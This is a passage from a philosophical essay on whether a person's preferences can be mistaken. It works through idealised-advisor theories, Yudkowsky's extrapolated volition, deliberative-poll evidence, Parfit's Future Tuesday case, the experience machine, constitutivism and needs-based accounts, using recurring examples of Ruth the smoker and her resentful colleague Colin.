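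In a comment on the LessWrong essay, Yudkowsky described how such a system might begin. Suppose a man is about to drink a glass of bleach, thinking it's water. A model that only predicts his behavior will predict that he drinks it. If the system can separate what he values from what he believes, it can replace his false belief with a true one and run the model again, and this time the modeled man asks for water. The system could then let the model reason for longer or give it more knowledge of itself. Yudkowsky conceded that an accurate model of a human would be very messy, and that getting coherent advice out of it is most of the difficulty.

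Brandt, Railton and Smith were trying to define what it is for a desire to be rational, for a life to go well, or for someone to have a reason to do something. As crazy88 and the co-author point out, extrapolated volition only has to estimate people's values well enough for the estimate to be acted on. It can therefore be wrong now and then and still be useful, whereas a definition must give a plausible answer in every case.

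### Does information remove malice?

Harsanyi excluded from social utility what he called antisocial preferences, including sadism, envy, resentment and malice. If this exclusion followed from better information, it would be a considerable success for the theory, because it would show that cruel people are wrong by their own standard.

Suppose Ruth's colleague Colin wants her to fall ill because she was promoted ahead of him. If he wrongly thinks she lied to get the job, learning the truth might end his desire. But he may know that she deserved the promotion and resent her all the more for it. Vividly understanding what emphysema would be like for her might then add to his enjoyment of the thought that she could get it.

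Someone could reply that Colin can't fully understand Ruth's suffering without sharing in it, and that he would then want it to stop. The first claim is plausible. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's article, describes a person who freely points out her friends' faults. Her advisor could grasp how uncomfortable this makes them only by empathising with them. But people can understand a pain without wanting to relieve it. A skilled bully, for example, needs to understand his victim's pain but has no wish to relieve it. Perhaps this is less common among people who know a great deal. That would be a lucky fact about human psychology, and a sadist who was an exception would still pass the test.

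Harsanyi based his argument for the exclusion on general goodwill, without mentioning information. He held that goodwill is the basis of our moral obligations to other people, and that no amount of it towards Colin could oblige anyone to help him hurt Ruth. Colin remains a member of the moral community, but others should disregard the hostile part of his personality. This is a reasonable moral position about which preferences others should count. It leaves open whether Colin is mistaken, because his malice could be one of his true preferences even if nobody is obliged to help him satisfy it.

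Robert Goodin came closer to deriving the exclusion from within a preference-based view. In *Laundering Preferences* (1986) he considered rules that filter preferences before they are added up, as opposed to rights that limit what a society may do with the total. He argued that we respect people's preferences because we respect the people, and that this reason does not support counting a preference that degrades someone. Goodin also noted that people filter some of their own preferences when they have to defend a proposal in public. Colin, for example, is unlikely to propose at a public meeting that Ruth should get ill. But speaking in public may change what he is willing to say more than what he wants, and respect for persons is a moral premise too. An economist who counted preferences only to satisfy as many as possible could reject that premise without overlooking any fact about Colin.

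Shemmer finds the same gap within a single person, since being well informed doesn't make an advisor kind, even to her own actual self. If the informed Ruth wanted leisure for herself and drudgery for the actual Ruth, we would conclude that she had a perverse wish to see Ruth suffer, not that drudgery was good for Ruth. Requiring the advisor to be benevolent would make the theory circular, because to be benevolent towards someone is to want to promote her well-being, which is what the theory was supposed to define. Shemmer would instead require that the advice be justifiable, at least in principle, to somebody Ruth has good reason to trust. He thinks the only coherent version of Railton's theory then fails to match what people ordinarily mean by well-being.

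Harsanyi's exclusion is therefore a separate moral premise. A theory can have more than one, but someone who condemns Colin's malice on Harsanyi's grounds is no longer judging him by what he would want if he knew more.

### Comparing lives known from the inside

Rosati begins with choices between a secular and a religious life, or a life in the arts and one in business. Each path would change what a person loves, hates and values, and Rosati doubts that any advisor could compare such lives fairly. As Norlin explains, choosing between licorice and peach ice cream is easier because eating licorice doesn't change a person's tastes. But someone who chooses a life of sympathetic attention to others over one of stubborn insensitivity is choosing which sensibilities to develop and which to stifle. To appreciate both lives fully, an advisor would have to change so completely between them that she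 would have no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

A year earlier, Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, had looked for a way to give one person all the necessary experience. The best he could find was for the advisor to live one life, lose her memory of it, live the next, and get all the memories back at the end. He saw several problems with this. For someone who has also lived as a cheerful atheist, suddenly remembering years of devout prayer may be very unlike having been devout. The advisor might also go mad. Even if she stayed sane, she might be so used to perfection that she would think her limited actual self better off dead. People's outlooks also change with time, so each person would have many informed selves, who might disagree.

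Crazy88 and the co-author suggest a parliament, adapting an idea of the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A computer would simulate many versions of Ruth, each developed along a different path, and let them vote and make trades. The parliament gives conflicting advisors a way to reach a decision, and no member has to live every life or lose her memory. But no member has all the relevant experience either. If most of Ruth's possible selves went mad, a parliament chosen at random would contain a mad majority. Crazy88 and the co-author accept that the gaps in members' experience might prevent the parliament from defining what is good for Ruth, though perhaps not from usefully estimating it. They don't claim to have solved the problem of the advisor who wishes her dead.

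Norlin's simpler reply is to require less knowledge. Rosati's arguments apply to theories in which the advisor knows everything about her options, not to a theory based on what Ruth would want if she knew as much as she is capable of knowing. Rosati herself writes of "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is calm and has taken in the information available. Ruth could meet such conditions and still be recognisably herself. But a modest amount of information might leave out the one experience that would have changed her mind.

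Rosati also asks why anyone should listen to an Ideal Advisor. Norlin compares the case to that of a chocolate-hater who learns that an imaginary chocolate-obsessed version of herself would order the black bottom pie. In a 1997 thesis, *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu defends full-information theories on this point by counting personal ideals among a person's motivations. If Ruth would like to be someone who can run for a bus, she already has a reason to care what a fitter and better-informed Ruth would tell her. This reply works only if Ruth has such an ideal. Norlin thinks it is an empirical question whether real people would care about their advisors' wishes.

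### Why improve the preferences first?

Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, asks what justifies the improvements. He compares them to checking a watch's battery before trusting the watch, which makes sense because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading somehow made it three o'clock, a weak battery would be no reason to distrust it. Similarly, if Ruth's preferences make things good for her, it is hard to see why anyone should improve them first. A theorist who answers that the improved preferences are more accurate seems to admit that they detect a value that was already there.

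Sobel's reply, that information gives Ruth an accurate idea of what her options are like, avoids this problem. Tasting pineapple teaches you what it is like without telling you that it is good, and whether it is good can then depend on whether you like it. But the reply covers only some of the improvements. Ruth doesn't learn more about cigarettes just by becoming calmer or more coherent, so a theorist who includes these improvements needs another reason to trust the calm and coherent Ruth over the irritable one.

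Enoch considers whether ordinary practice supplies the reason, since people trust their desires more when they are familiar with the options. He answers that ordinary people also think they are finding out about something independent of their desires. But he concedes that a philosopher who wants to revise the way people think about value, rather than describe it, is in a better position. Sobel notes that Brandt and Railton both offered their theories as revisions of this kind, so the concession exempts two of the main targets.

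### The rational agent inside the person

Behavioural economists have their own version of the view. When they find that people's choices depend on how the options are presented, they infer an error and try to recover the preferences that people would have shown without it. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden call this preference purification. In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016), they argue that economists who do it picture a human being as a perfectly rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts those preferences before they are expressed.

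A cafeteria customer takes cake when cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when fruit is there. Anyone trying to work out which she really prefers has to assume that her preference would not depend on the display if she reasoned without error. But she may have made no error. She may feel more like eating whatever she sees first, and know this about herself. Better reasoning would not then help her decide which of the two feelings to ignore. Infante and his co-authors find no psychological theory to support the assumption that a consistent set of preferences lies beneath such choices.

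Hausman replied in *On the Econ Within* (2016) that an economist can correct particular mistakes without believing in any inner agent. If the customer chose the cake because a label gave the wrong number of calories, we can ask what she would have chosen with the right label. That seems correct, and it preserves much of what Brandt and Railton wanted, because neither claimed that the improved preferences were already in the person's head. The critique is more damaging when the economist's only evidence of a mistake is that two answers don't match, as in the health surveys. The choice between the cake and the fruit may not involve a mistake at all.

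### The choices that idealisation leaves open

Even a well-chosen list of improvements may not lead to a single result. Suppose the improved Ruth spends a month on a lung ward and a month with a group of contented old smokers. If she visits the ward first, she might come to think of the smokers as people who haven't been diagnosed yet. If she meets the smokers first, she might see the patients as unlucky. She has the same information either way, and the theory gives no reason to prefer one order to the other.

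Information also may not settle the conflict between Ruth's desire to smoke and her wish to be rid of that desire. Most theorists would give priority to the wish, but facts about what smoking does to the lungs don't establish that it should come first. For the same reason, facts don't determine how far she should give up particular desires to make her desires as a whole more coherent.

Ruth could choose the procedure herself, but the choice would have to rest on either her present preferences or her improved ones. If it rests on her present preferences, her views about procedures are beyond criticism, which is the sort of infallibility the theory was meant to avoid. If it rests on her improved preferences, someone must already have settled how to improve them. Her endorsing the procedure after going through it isn't enough, because successful brainwashing would also win her endorsement. She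 could have a second panel of advisors check the first, but she might then want a third to check the second.

Defenders can accept a good deal of this, because a standard can be vague at the edges and still be usable, just as people use the word "bald" without knowing how many hairs it allows. The man with the bleach is mistaken on any reasonable list of improvements, since no remotely plausible version of him wants to drink it. But if some informed versions of Ruth smoke and others don't, the standard doesn't settle whether she should smoke. She can listen to all of them and still have to decide for herself, and it would be odd to describe that decision as finding out what she wanted all along.

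Extrapolating a whole society adds a difficulty, because Yudkowsky's formula involves predicting how people would develop together. Values change as people argue, copy one another and invent things. Systems with this much feedback are often chaotic, meaning that small differences at the start grow into large ones. Errors in predicting such a system grow roughly in proportion to e^(t/τ), where t is the time ahead and τ is a period characteristic of the system. A forecaster looking ten such periods ahead must start with an error about 22,000 times smaller than the one she can accept at the end. She would also have to predict future discoveries, which she couldn't do in detail without making them herself.

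Nobody has measured τ for human values, so the argument rests on an analogy with systems such as the weather. Even if values are chaotic, an extrapolation might find the range within which they tend to stay, just as meteorologists can say a lot about the climate in Leeds in ten years' time without knowing whether it will rain there on a given day. Yudkowsky intended the extrapolation to be run once, as a starting point, and meant the system to act where the extrapolated values agree. That makes chaos less dangerous, though it could leave the system with very little to act on.

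### Does anyone converge?

Some of these theories depend on convergence more than others. Railton's allows Ruth and Colin to want different lives once they are informed, as long as there is a definite answer for each. Smith's requires all fully rational people to agree, and Yudkowsky's requires a lot of agreement across humanity. Nobody can observe fully informed people, so the nearest evidence comes from deliberative polls, in which researchers survey a random sample of citizens, give them information and time to discuss it, and survey them again.

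In September 2019 the political scientist James Fishkin and his colleagues brought about 520 registered American voters to Dallas for a long weekend called America in One Room. The participants read briefing materials, talked in moderated small groups, and questioned experts on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. A control group of about 840 people answered the same survey questions without attending. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021) reports large changes among the participants. The share of Republicans who wanted to make undocumented immigrants leave the country before applying to live there legally fell from about 80 per cent to about 40 per cent. Among Democrats, support for a $15 federal minimum wage fell from roughly 80 per cent to 60 per cent. The control group showed no comparable change.

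Fishkin and colleagues studied a larger online event in *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025). In 2021, nearly a thousand Americans discussed climate and energy policy in small video groups moderated by software. Participants from both parties became more supportive of stronger action on climate change. The study again used a control group.

Such striking movement after a few days' discussion is not the general rule. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013), Christian List and colleagues compared people's rankings before and after several earlier polls. Participants became more likely to see the options as lying along a common scale, such as from less public spending to more, but agreement about which option was best generally didn't increase. In *Deliberative Distortions?* (2022), Robert Luskin and colleagues examined how opinions on each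 issue changed within each small group in 21 deliberative polls. Across 2,601 such cases, they found only a faint tendency for members' views to become more alike. They welcomed this result because they were checking for social pressure, but it is discouraging for anyone hoping that information makes people agree.

Even complete agreement after a weekend's discussion would be much weaker evidence than it looks. Most of the questions were about policies, which people want largely as means to other things. A Republican who changes his mind about immigration may have learned something about how the law works while caring about the same things as before. The participants, all citizens of one country at one time, also read the same selected briefing materials and talked to one another. They could have moved closer together because of what they read or because they liked the people at their table.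 Neither would show that they'd agree after learning everything relevant in different ways. The polls do show that a substantial number of people will revise a firmly stated preference when they get better information and the other side listens to them. To find out whether people's final preferences depend on how they learn the facts, researchers would have to give similar groups the same facts in different orders, with different companions, and ask what they had come to want for its own sake.

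## The view that some reasons hold whatever a person wants

Suppose Ruth learns everything relevant about smoking, thinks about it calmly, and still prefers to smoke. If her better-informed preferences set the standard, she isn't making a mistake. Many philosophers think she could still be wrong, because people usually want things for reasons, which are facts about the things they want. Someone reads a book because it is witty, or helps a stranger because the stranger needs help. Derek Parfit, who gave examples like these in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), conceded that they don't settle the matter. A book's account of the causes of the First World War may be a reason to read it only for people who want to know the causes. Believers in desire-independent reasons think that some reasons apply to people whatever they want.

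Constitutivists also think some norms apply to everyone, whatever they want. They try to derive these norms from what it is to act, without first assuming that anything is worth wanting.

### The man who doesn't mind future Tuesdays

Parfit imagines a hedonist who cares greatly about the quality of his future experiences, and equally about every part of his future except Tuesdays. During any Tuesday he minds what is happening to him just as other people would. But he never cares about pain or pleasure on a future Tuesday, so he would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a much milder one next Wednesday. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt far more and that he will be the one in pain. He also knows that Tuesday is just a name in a conventional calendar, and he has no other belief that would explain his indifference.

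Parfit imagines a man who prefers the worse of two pains only because it will fall on a Tuesday. He argues that the day is no reason to prefer it, and that preferring the worse of two pains for no reason is irrational. Since the man has made no factual error, Parfit concludes that Hume's followers are wrong to say that a preference free of such errors cannot be criticized as irrational.

Parfit objects to a narrow set of preferences, those that draw an arbitrary line between equally bad pains. Another of his imaginary men cares equally about everything in the next twelve months and half as much about everything later. He would choose three weeks of pain in thirteen months' time over two weeks of pain in eleven months' time, because he counts the three weeks as one and a half. A third man gives generously to flood victims who live within a mile of his home and ignores those who live a quarter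 of a mile further out. But Parfit thinks nobody is irrational for loving cold showers or hating the squeak of chalk, and he approves of Thomas Nagel's example of a person who wants there to be parsley on the moon just because he likes the idea. Even choosing the worse of two pains can be rational for someone who wants to do penance or become tougher.

Ruth isn't much like any of these men, so Parfit's clearest examples don't show that she is irrational. She smokes because she enjoys it, and enjoyment is a reason on almost anyone's view. If she also cares less about being seventy because it is a long way off, she has what Parfit calls the bias towards the near, which involves no sharp cutoff. He reports that many writers call this bias irrational, but he allows that distance in time may be a defensible ground for caring less.

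Parfit returned to the subject in *On What Matters* (2011) with what Sobel, in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, calls the Agony Argument. It says that everyone has a reason now to avoid future agony, and that subjectivism is false because it can't account for this reason. Subjectivists think that all reasons depend on the person's own desires or similar attitudes. Sobel agrees that we have the reason but thinks subjectivists can account for it. They could say that future desires also count. The man will desperately want the pain to stop on Tuesday, and that might give him a reason on Monday to avoid it. But on Monday he doesn't care what he will want on Tuesday. If he must take it into account anyway, at least one requirement applies to him whatever he now wants.

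### Radios and saucers of mud

Warren Quinn raised a more basic doubt, about whether desires give people reasons at all. He imagined a man who turns on every radio he finds switched off. The man is simply disposed to do this, and doesn't want to hear music or news or to avoid silence. If a desire is just a disposition to act, he has a desire to turn on radios, yet it seems to give him no reason to do so.

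A woman might behave in exactly the same way because a playing radio seems good to her and she feels satisfied when she hears one come on. We would much more naturally say that she wants the radios on. But then her desire involves seeing something good about its object, and a critic can ask whether she is right. A Humean could reply that the man lacks a real desire because he feels no attraction or satisfaction, and that such feelings needn't be judgements about what is good. That reply explains what is odd about the man without appealing to reasons independent of desire.

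In *Intention*, Anscombe considers someone who says he wants a saucer of mud. We would ask what he wants it for. If he says he doesn't want it for anything and there is nothing attractive about it, we wouldn't understand him. Gosling, in *Desirability Characterisations*, attributes to her the view that a series of such questions must end with an answer that shows what is desirable about the thing. "Because it's pleasant" might be such an answer, since there would be little point in asking why anybody wants what is pleasant.

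Bond (1981) writes in *On Desiring the Desirable* that, for Anscombe, the thing wanted need not really be good, but the good that the person sees in it must be "one of the many forms of good". This restricts what people can intelligibly want, but only loosely. Ruth can say that cigarettes are pleasant, and Colin, her resentful colleague, can say that it would be satisfying to see her fall ill. Anscombe's test may rule out the plain desire for mud, but it doesn't rank the desires that pass.

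### Does describing the man in full excuse him?

Sharon Street, who has also used evolution to argue against objective values, replied to Parfit in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*. She thinks the man seems irrational because Parfit describes him so briefly, and that once we fill in the details, he is either less irrational than he seemed or hard to imagine. The blog post *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) sets out her two ways of filling them in and argues against her.

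Perhaps the man doesn't mind Tuesday's agony until Tuesday begins, and then tries to undo what he arranged the day before. It is almost as if a different person took over his body once a week. Some of our disapproval might then be moral, because the Monday man is imposing suffering on someone who objects to it.

Or perhaps he remains indifferent to Tuesday's pain even while he is having it. Street calls this man Indy and compares him to a Buddhist monk who stays detached from the pain of walking on hot coals. Indy feels the pain on Tuesdays but remains calm, so he may not suffer much. If so, it is sensible for him to schedule his operations for Tuesdays.

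Parfit's man minds pain on Tuesdays in the ordinary way, and Indy doesn't. The version in which the attitude changes at midnight is much closer to Parfit's. Street describes that version fairly, but her description doesn't make the man look any more reasonable. Suppose he has a mild operation booked for Wednesday. On Monday he would pay £10 to exchange it for an agonising one on Tuesday, and on Tuesday morning he would pay another £10 to change back. He ends up with the original operation and £20 less. A Humean who requires consistency over time can criticise him for this without saying anything about the badness of pain. However, he could also become consistent by learning not to mind pain on Tuesdays either, and consistency gives him no reason to prefer one solution to the other.

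The blog post suggests a better test of Indy. In its version, his indifference depends on believing that it is Tuesday, so if he were misled about the date, the pain would be as bad as on any other day. He can choose either intense suffering on Tuesday, while a machine convinces him that it is Wednesday, or moderate suffering on Wednesday. If he chooses the moderate suffering, he wasn't indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses the intense suffering, it will hurt him even though it is Tuesday, and he looks as irrational as Parfit said.

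This is a good answer to Street's account of Indy. She can still say that nobody can properly picture a man who would choose the intense suffering, so our reaction to him is weak evidence. Parfit anticipated this kind of objection and therefore compared the Tuesday man with people who discount the future. But the verdict becomes less certain as cases get closer to ordinary life. Philosophers disagree about the common bias towards the near, although nearly everyone agrees about the imaginary Tuesday man.

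On Michael Smith's theory, a fully rational person makes her desires more coherent and unified. This standard might seem to give grounds for criticising the man without appealing to desire-independent reasons, because he makes an exception for one day in seven. But a man who was indifferent to his own future agony every day would have more unified preferences. Anyone who thinks this second man would be even more irrational is relying on the badness of agony, as Parfit does.

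### Lists of what is good for people

It is easy to accept that a person has reason to avoid agony whatever she wants. Objective-list theories make a similar claim about a wider range of things, holding that some things are good for a person whether or not she wants them. The usual candidates include knowledge, friendship, achievement and pleasure. These are theories of welfare, so they leave open whether a person could have reason to give up her own good for somebody else's. Martha Nussbaum's list of capabilities is similar, but its purpose is political. It is meant to guide what governments secure for their citizens.

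Critics usually complain that such lists are arbitrary. If someone includes friendship but leaves out fame, critics can fairly ask what the things on the list have in common. A philosopher who has no answer may just be listing what philosophers like, and Bentham refused to call that kind of standard a principle.

One answer is that every theory has to leave some claim about what is good unexplained. A hedonist says that only pleasure is good for people, but he can say little more about why than someone who adds friendship. His list is shorter, but it could still be wrong. We can test each item by comparing two lives that are otherwise alike. Suppose two women enjoy their lives equally, but one has friends who love her and the other has friends who despise her and hide it well. If the first life is better for the woman who lives it, friendship matters apart from how it feels. This method is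 respectable, but it relies on judgements about cases that critics may not share.

Pleasure still has an advantage, because a person who is enjoying herself can hardly be indifferent to it, whereas she might have knowledge or a family and get nothing from either. Fanciullo's example of Ann, who is bored by her job and manipulated by her family, was meant to show this. Hybrid theories are meant to avoid the difficulty by counting a thing as good for a person only if it is worth having and she wants or enjoys it. Parfit suggested a theory of this kind at the end of *Reasons and Persons*. On such a theory, Ann's job does her no good while it bores her, and Colin gains nothing from gloating over Ruth's illness, because that isn't worth enjoying.

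But a hybrid theory can have harsh implications. John Rawls imagined a clever man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. If counting grass isn't worth doing, then under a strict hybrid theory he gets no benefit from what he loves. The theorist could avoid this by making pleasure itself one of the things worth enjoying, but then Colin benefits too.

We can't conclude much about Ruth from either kind of theory until someone weighs the items. A life that was at least as good as another on every item and better on one would be better overall. But smoking gives Ruth more pleasure now and will probably give her fewer years of friendship and everything else on the list, so two people could accept the same list and disagree about what she should do. If Ruth would take no pleasure in being fit, a hybrid theorist can tell her that it would be good for her to learn to enjoy it, but not that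 being fit is good for her without that enjoyment.

### The experience machine

Robert Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), is the most famous comparison of two lives that differ in something other than how they feel. A person floats in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain. The machine gives her whatever experiences she chose beforehand, such as those of writing a great novel or making a friend, and she doesn't know she is in it. Nozick thought most of us would refuse to plug in for life, because we want to do things and be a certain kind of person as well as experience these things.

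The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* identifies the thought experiment's target as mental statism, the theory that a person's welfare depends only on her mental states. If that theory were true, and the machine gave her better experiences than ordinary life, she would be better off inside. Philosophers who think she wouldn't be better off conclude that the theory is false. Many of them have cited people's refusal to plug in as evidence, which assumes people refuse because they value reality.

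Felipe De Brigard tested that assumption by reversing the story. In the version retold in The Chronicle of Higher Education, a man comes to your door and tells you that your brain was connected to a machine by mistake and that your whole life so far has been a computer program. He asks whether you want to be unplugged. If people refuse Nozick's machine because they want reality, they should say yes.

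De Brigard published the results, all from students, in 2010. Of those told that they were really inmates of a maximum-security prison, 87 per cent chose to stay connected, compared with half of those told that they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco. Of those told nothing about their real lives, 46 per cent chose to stay, and the figure rose to 59 per cent when he added that life outside was nothing like the life they had known. He attributed the pattern to status quo bias, a preference for things as they are. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) repeats this explanation, adds aversion to risk, and points out that people find meaning in online worlds such as Second Life.

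Basil Smith objected in 2011 that leaving the machine would also mean losing everyone you know. A woman who stays connected because she can't bear to leave her husband is not just attached to what is familiar, even if he turns out to be a simulation. Smith's own experiments suggest that such losses explain some of the apparent status quo bias in De Brigard's results, but they don't seem to explain all of it.

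Weijers, in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, agrees with De Brigard that status quo bias best explains why people refuse the machine. He then tried to design a fairer question in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2014). Only about 16 per cent of his participants chose the machine in Nozick's original story. When he removed distractions, such as worries about whether the machine would work, the share rose by 16 percentage points. It rose by another 12 points when participants chose on behalf of a stranger, and by 12 more when they learned that the stranger had already spent half his time in a machine, which brought it to a little over half. In 2018 Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found that 29 per cent of people would enter a machine, but 53 per cent would take a pill that gave them similar experiences.

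Reality may still matter to people, because status quo bias affects both versions of the story. If it inclines people to refuse Nozick's machine, it also inclines them to stay in De Brigard's, yet 54 per cent of those who knew nothing about their real lives chose to leave.

A crude calculation separates the two effects. Let r be the percentage of people who would choose reality if neither life were already theirs, and s the number of percentage points that familiarity adds to whichever life they have. Weijers's result for Nozick's story gives r + s = 84, and De Brigard's result gives r − s = 54, so r is 69 and s is 15. With De Brigard's other figure, for participants who knew that life outside was very different, r falls to about 63. In Weijers's final version, which is meant to remove the bias directly, it is nearer 45. These numbers come from different people who read different stories,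 so they are only a rough guide. They suggest that a large share of people care about reality for its own sake and another large share would give it up for a more pleasant life.

This weakens the argument against mental statism, which relied on almost everybody refusing. Some philosophers reply that untrained survey respondents don't answer the intended question, because they can't set aside concerns such as the risk of a breakdown. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the expertise objection. It is a good reason to distrust the raw percentages, but it doesn't show that philosophers are free from status quo bias.

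Even if everyone refused to enter the experience machine, that would give only limited support to an objective list. If everyone wanted to live in reality, doing so would also be good for them on theories that define a person's good as what they would want if well informed. An objective-list theorist who includes contact with reality also has to say that people who understand the machine and would happily enter it are mistaken about their own good. The surveys suggest there may be many such people, so the theorist can no longer argue that hardly anyone disagrees, though she may still be right.

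### Norms that come with acting

Constitutivists want a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's intuitions about particular cases. They compare acting to playing a game such as chess. A person who systematically ignores the rules of chess isn't playing chess, so the rules bind anyone who is. People can avoid those rules by not playing, but if there were rules they had to follow in order to act at all, losing interest wouldn't exempt them.

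Christine Korsgaard developed an argument of this kind in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) and later work. People can step back from an impulse and ask whether to act on it, and to answer they need a reason. Korsgaard thinks reasons come from practical identities, the descriptions under which people value themselves, such as being a nurse or somebody's mother. Ruth could give up any one of these identities, but she would still need some identity, because without one she would have no reason to do anything. This need comes from her nature as a reflective being, which Korsgaard calls her humanity. So if Ruth takes herself to have any reasons, she must value her humanity. Korsgaard then argues that reasons are essentially shareable, so Ruth must also value humanity in other people and therefore has moral obligations to them.

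In her later work, Korsgaard adds that an action has to come from the whole person. If Ruth gives way to whichever impulse is strongest, the impulse moves her and she hasn't really acted. For the action to be her own, she must act on a principle she could accept for all similar cases. By doing so she makes herself a single agent, which Korsgaard calls self-constitution.

David Velleman starts from a less ambitious idea. A belief is mistaken if it is false, because believing something involves aiming at the truth. He thinks action has a similar aim, which comes from people's wish to understand what they are doing. Someone walking down a street who suddenly forgets where he is going will usually stop until he remembers. People tend to do what they expect to do next, partly because their own behaviour would otherwise baffle them. On this theory, a reason for doing something is a consideration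 that would make it intelligible to the person who does it, given her motives and character. The more sense her action makes to her, the better her reasons support it.

### The shmagent

Enoch objected in 2006 that even if these theories are right about agency, we can ask why anybody should be an agent. He imagines a "shmagent", who resembles an agent but lacks whatever aim is supposed to be essential to agency. If Korsgaard tells the shmagent that he can't act without trying to constitute himself, he can answer that he is happy not to act and will perform "shmactions" instead. The rules of chess give someone who doesn't care about chess no reason to follow them. Enoch thinks the rules of agency likewise need support from some further reason to be an agent, which can't come from the rules themselves.

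Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, replies that agency differs from chess because a person is acting whether they play or walk away from the board. A player can leave the game to think about whether it is worth playing, but nobody can leave agency to think about whether to be an agent, because weighing reasons is itself an exercise of agency. If the shmagent is really arguing with Korsgaard, he is already doing what he says he doesn't care about. A creature that truly didn't care might make the same sounds, but Ferrero says this would be no more of a challenge than a parrot reciting them.

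Enoch also considers someone who admits that he can't stop being an agent but takes part half-heartedly, without accepting the aims of agency as his own. A man could play chess that way if someone held a gun to his head. Ferrero answers that such a man is only pretending to play chess, and that because pretending is itself intentional, nobody can pretend to be an agent without being one.

This seems right as a reply to the shmagent as an opponent in an argument, but it is less clear that it gives the norms any authority. Perhaps people can't help trying to make sense of what they do, just as they can't help seeing one line as longer than another in an optical illusion, but being unable to stop doing something doesn't make it correct. Ferrero partly accepts this point. He says constitutivism disarms this kind of sceptic without refuting him, and he thinks that is good enough.

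Other defenders say that Enoch asks for the wrong thing. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* argues that the nature of agency could give agents reasons to act even if there is no reason to be an agent. Silverstein similarly denies that agency must justify itself for its norm to have authority. In the same way, a person can have a reason to keep her body out of a fire without having a reason to have a body that feels pain. But most people would explain her reason by saying that pain is bad. A constitutivist needs a comparable explanation of why the aims of agency matter, and she cannot borrow it from Parfit without giving up on deriving it from agency.

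### How much such norms could require

Even if Ferrero's reply to Enoch succeeds completely, it must still yield norms with some content, a question he deliberately leaves aside. His defence needs only a very general idea of an agent as someone who can guide her conduct by what she takes to be reasons, and can ask for and give reasons. Such an agent probably has to take suitable means to her ends and avoid plans that defeat each other. A moderate Humean would accept most of this. Hume's man who would rather see the world destroyed than scratch his finger could easily meet these requirements.

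Velleman's theory may require a little more. People understand themselves more easily if their projects fit together and other people can understand them too, and Velleman thinks this favours decent behaviour without guaranteeing it. But what makes sense to someone depends on what he is already like. Colin, for example, knows why he hopes Ruth will fall ill, and being kind to her might puzzle him.

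Only Korsgaard's argument would clearly justify condemning Colin. It depends on the step from valuing his own humanity to valuing Ruth's, and he can resist that step by saying that each person's humanity gives reasons only to that person. Korsgaard answers that reasons can't be private, any more than the meanings of words can. That is a large claim, and many people who act, argue and plan don't seem committed to it.

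Enoch's objection is then harder to dismiss. If being an agent requires respecting everyone's humanity, Colin may not count as a full agent, but he can still choose, deliberate and answer questions about what he is doing. He is a shmagent who can take part in the conversation. Ferrero acknowledges that shmagents who closely resemble agents may cause trouble for a particular account of agency, though not for constitutivism in general. Such shmagents are easier to find when a constitutivist includes more requirements in her account.

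Ruth would probably satisfy any of these accounts. She smokes for a reason, she understands why she does it, and she would accept the same choice from anyone who enjoyed cigarettes as much as she does. A constitutivist might object that she is ending her agency early by shortening her life. But norms for people who are acting don't automatically require them to keep acting as long as possible. Ferrero himself allows that an agent could have a good enough reason to give up agency altogether.

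## The view that human needs and survival set the standard

Ruth's doctor can also point out that smoking may kill her, and that she needs to be alive for almost anything else she wants to do. The value of enjoying cigarettes is partly a matter of taste, but it seems a physiologist could tell Ruth whether she needs working lungs to avoid serious harm. If needs set the standard, facts about human beings might show that a preference is mistaken. Theorists disagree about how much people need. Their views range from only what is required to pursue any goal at all to everything that makes a human life go well.

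### What anyone needs in order to pursue anything

People have to survive to satisfy almost any of their preferences. Ruth has to be alive to enjoy her cigarettes or finish a crossword. Len Doyal and Ian Gough built a theory on this sort of observation in *A Theory of Human Need* (1991). In the chapter "Physical Health and Autonomy", they describe serious harm as a lasting and fundamental impairment of someone's ability to take part in social life.

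In *Climate Change and Sustainable Welfare*, Gough (2014) restates the argument that people must be able to form aims, work out how to achieve them, and act, whatever their goals are. Someone on life support in a deep coma is alive but can do none of this, so the basic need is for physical health, not bare survival. People also need autonomy, which Gough defines as the ability to make informed choices about what to do and how to do it. Autonomy requires a sound enough mind, some understanding of one's culture, and the chance to do things that matter in any society, such as working or bringing up children.

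Doyal and Gough think this holds everywhere. People in different cultures explain tuberculosis differently, but it disables all of them, and they usually see their condition as abnormal and try to overcome it. People can meet the same need in different ways. For example, rice and potatoes can both prevent hunger. The theory therefore lists eleven intermediate needs that apply in all cultures, including clean water, safe childbirth and economic security. Doyal and Gough left out sexual relationships because some people live healthy and autonomous lives without them.

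Unlike a preference, a need doesn't depend on what a person knows or wants. A diabetic needs insulin even if she has never heard of it. Needs can also be fully met, whereas standard economics sets no limit to what people may want. And meeting one need can't make up for leaving another unmet, so extra schooling is no help to a starving child. Gough quotes Henry Shue's complaint that economists put a starving child's wish for water in the same category as an epicure's wish for more seasoning.

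By this standard, a preference is mistaken if acting on it would destroy the person's health or her ability to choose. Ruth's preference looks mistaken if smoking will leave her too breathless to work. But the standard doesn't determine which goals healthy, autonomous people should pursue. It allows a life spent counting blades of grass. It also allows Parfit's man not to mind pain on future Tuesdays, provided he recovers from his operation.

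The argument also proves less about Ruth than it seems to. A driver needs petrol to go anywhere, but she makes no mistake by using it up on a trip she wants to take. Ruth could say that she is using up her health in the same way. The doctor can answer that Ruth will have other goals at seventy and will be unable to pursue them. That is probably true, but it brings back the dispute about how much she must care now about her seventy-year-old self.

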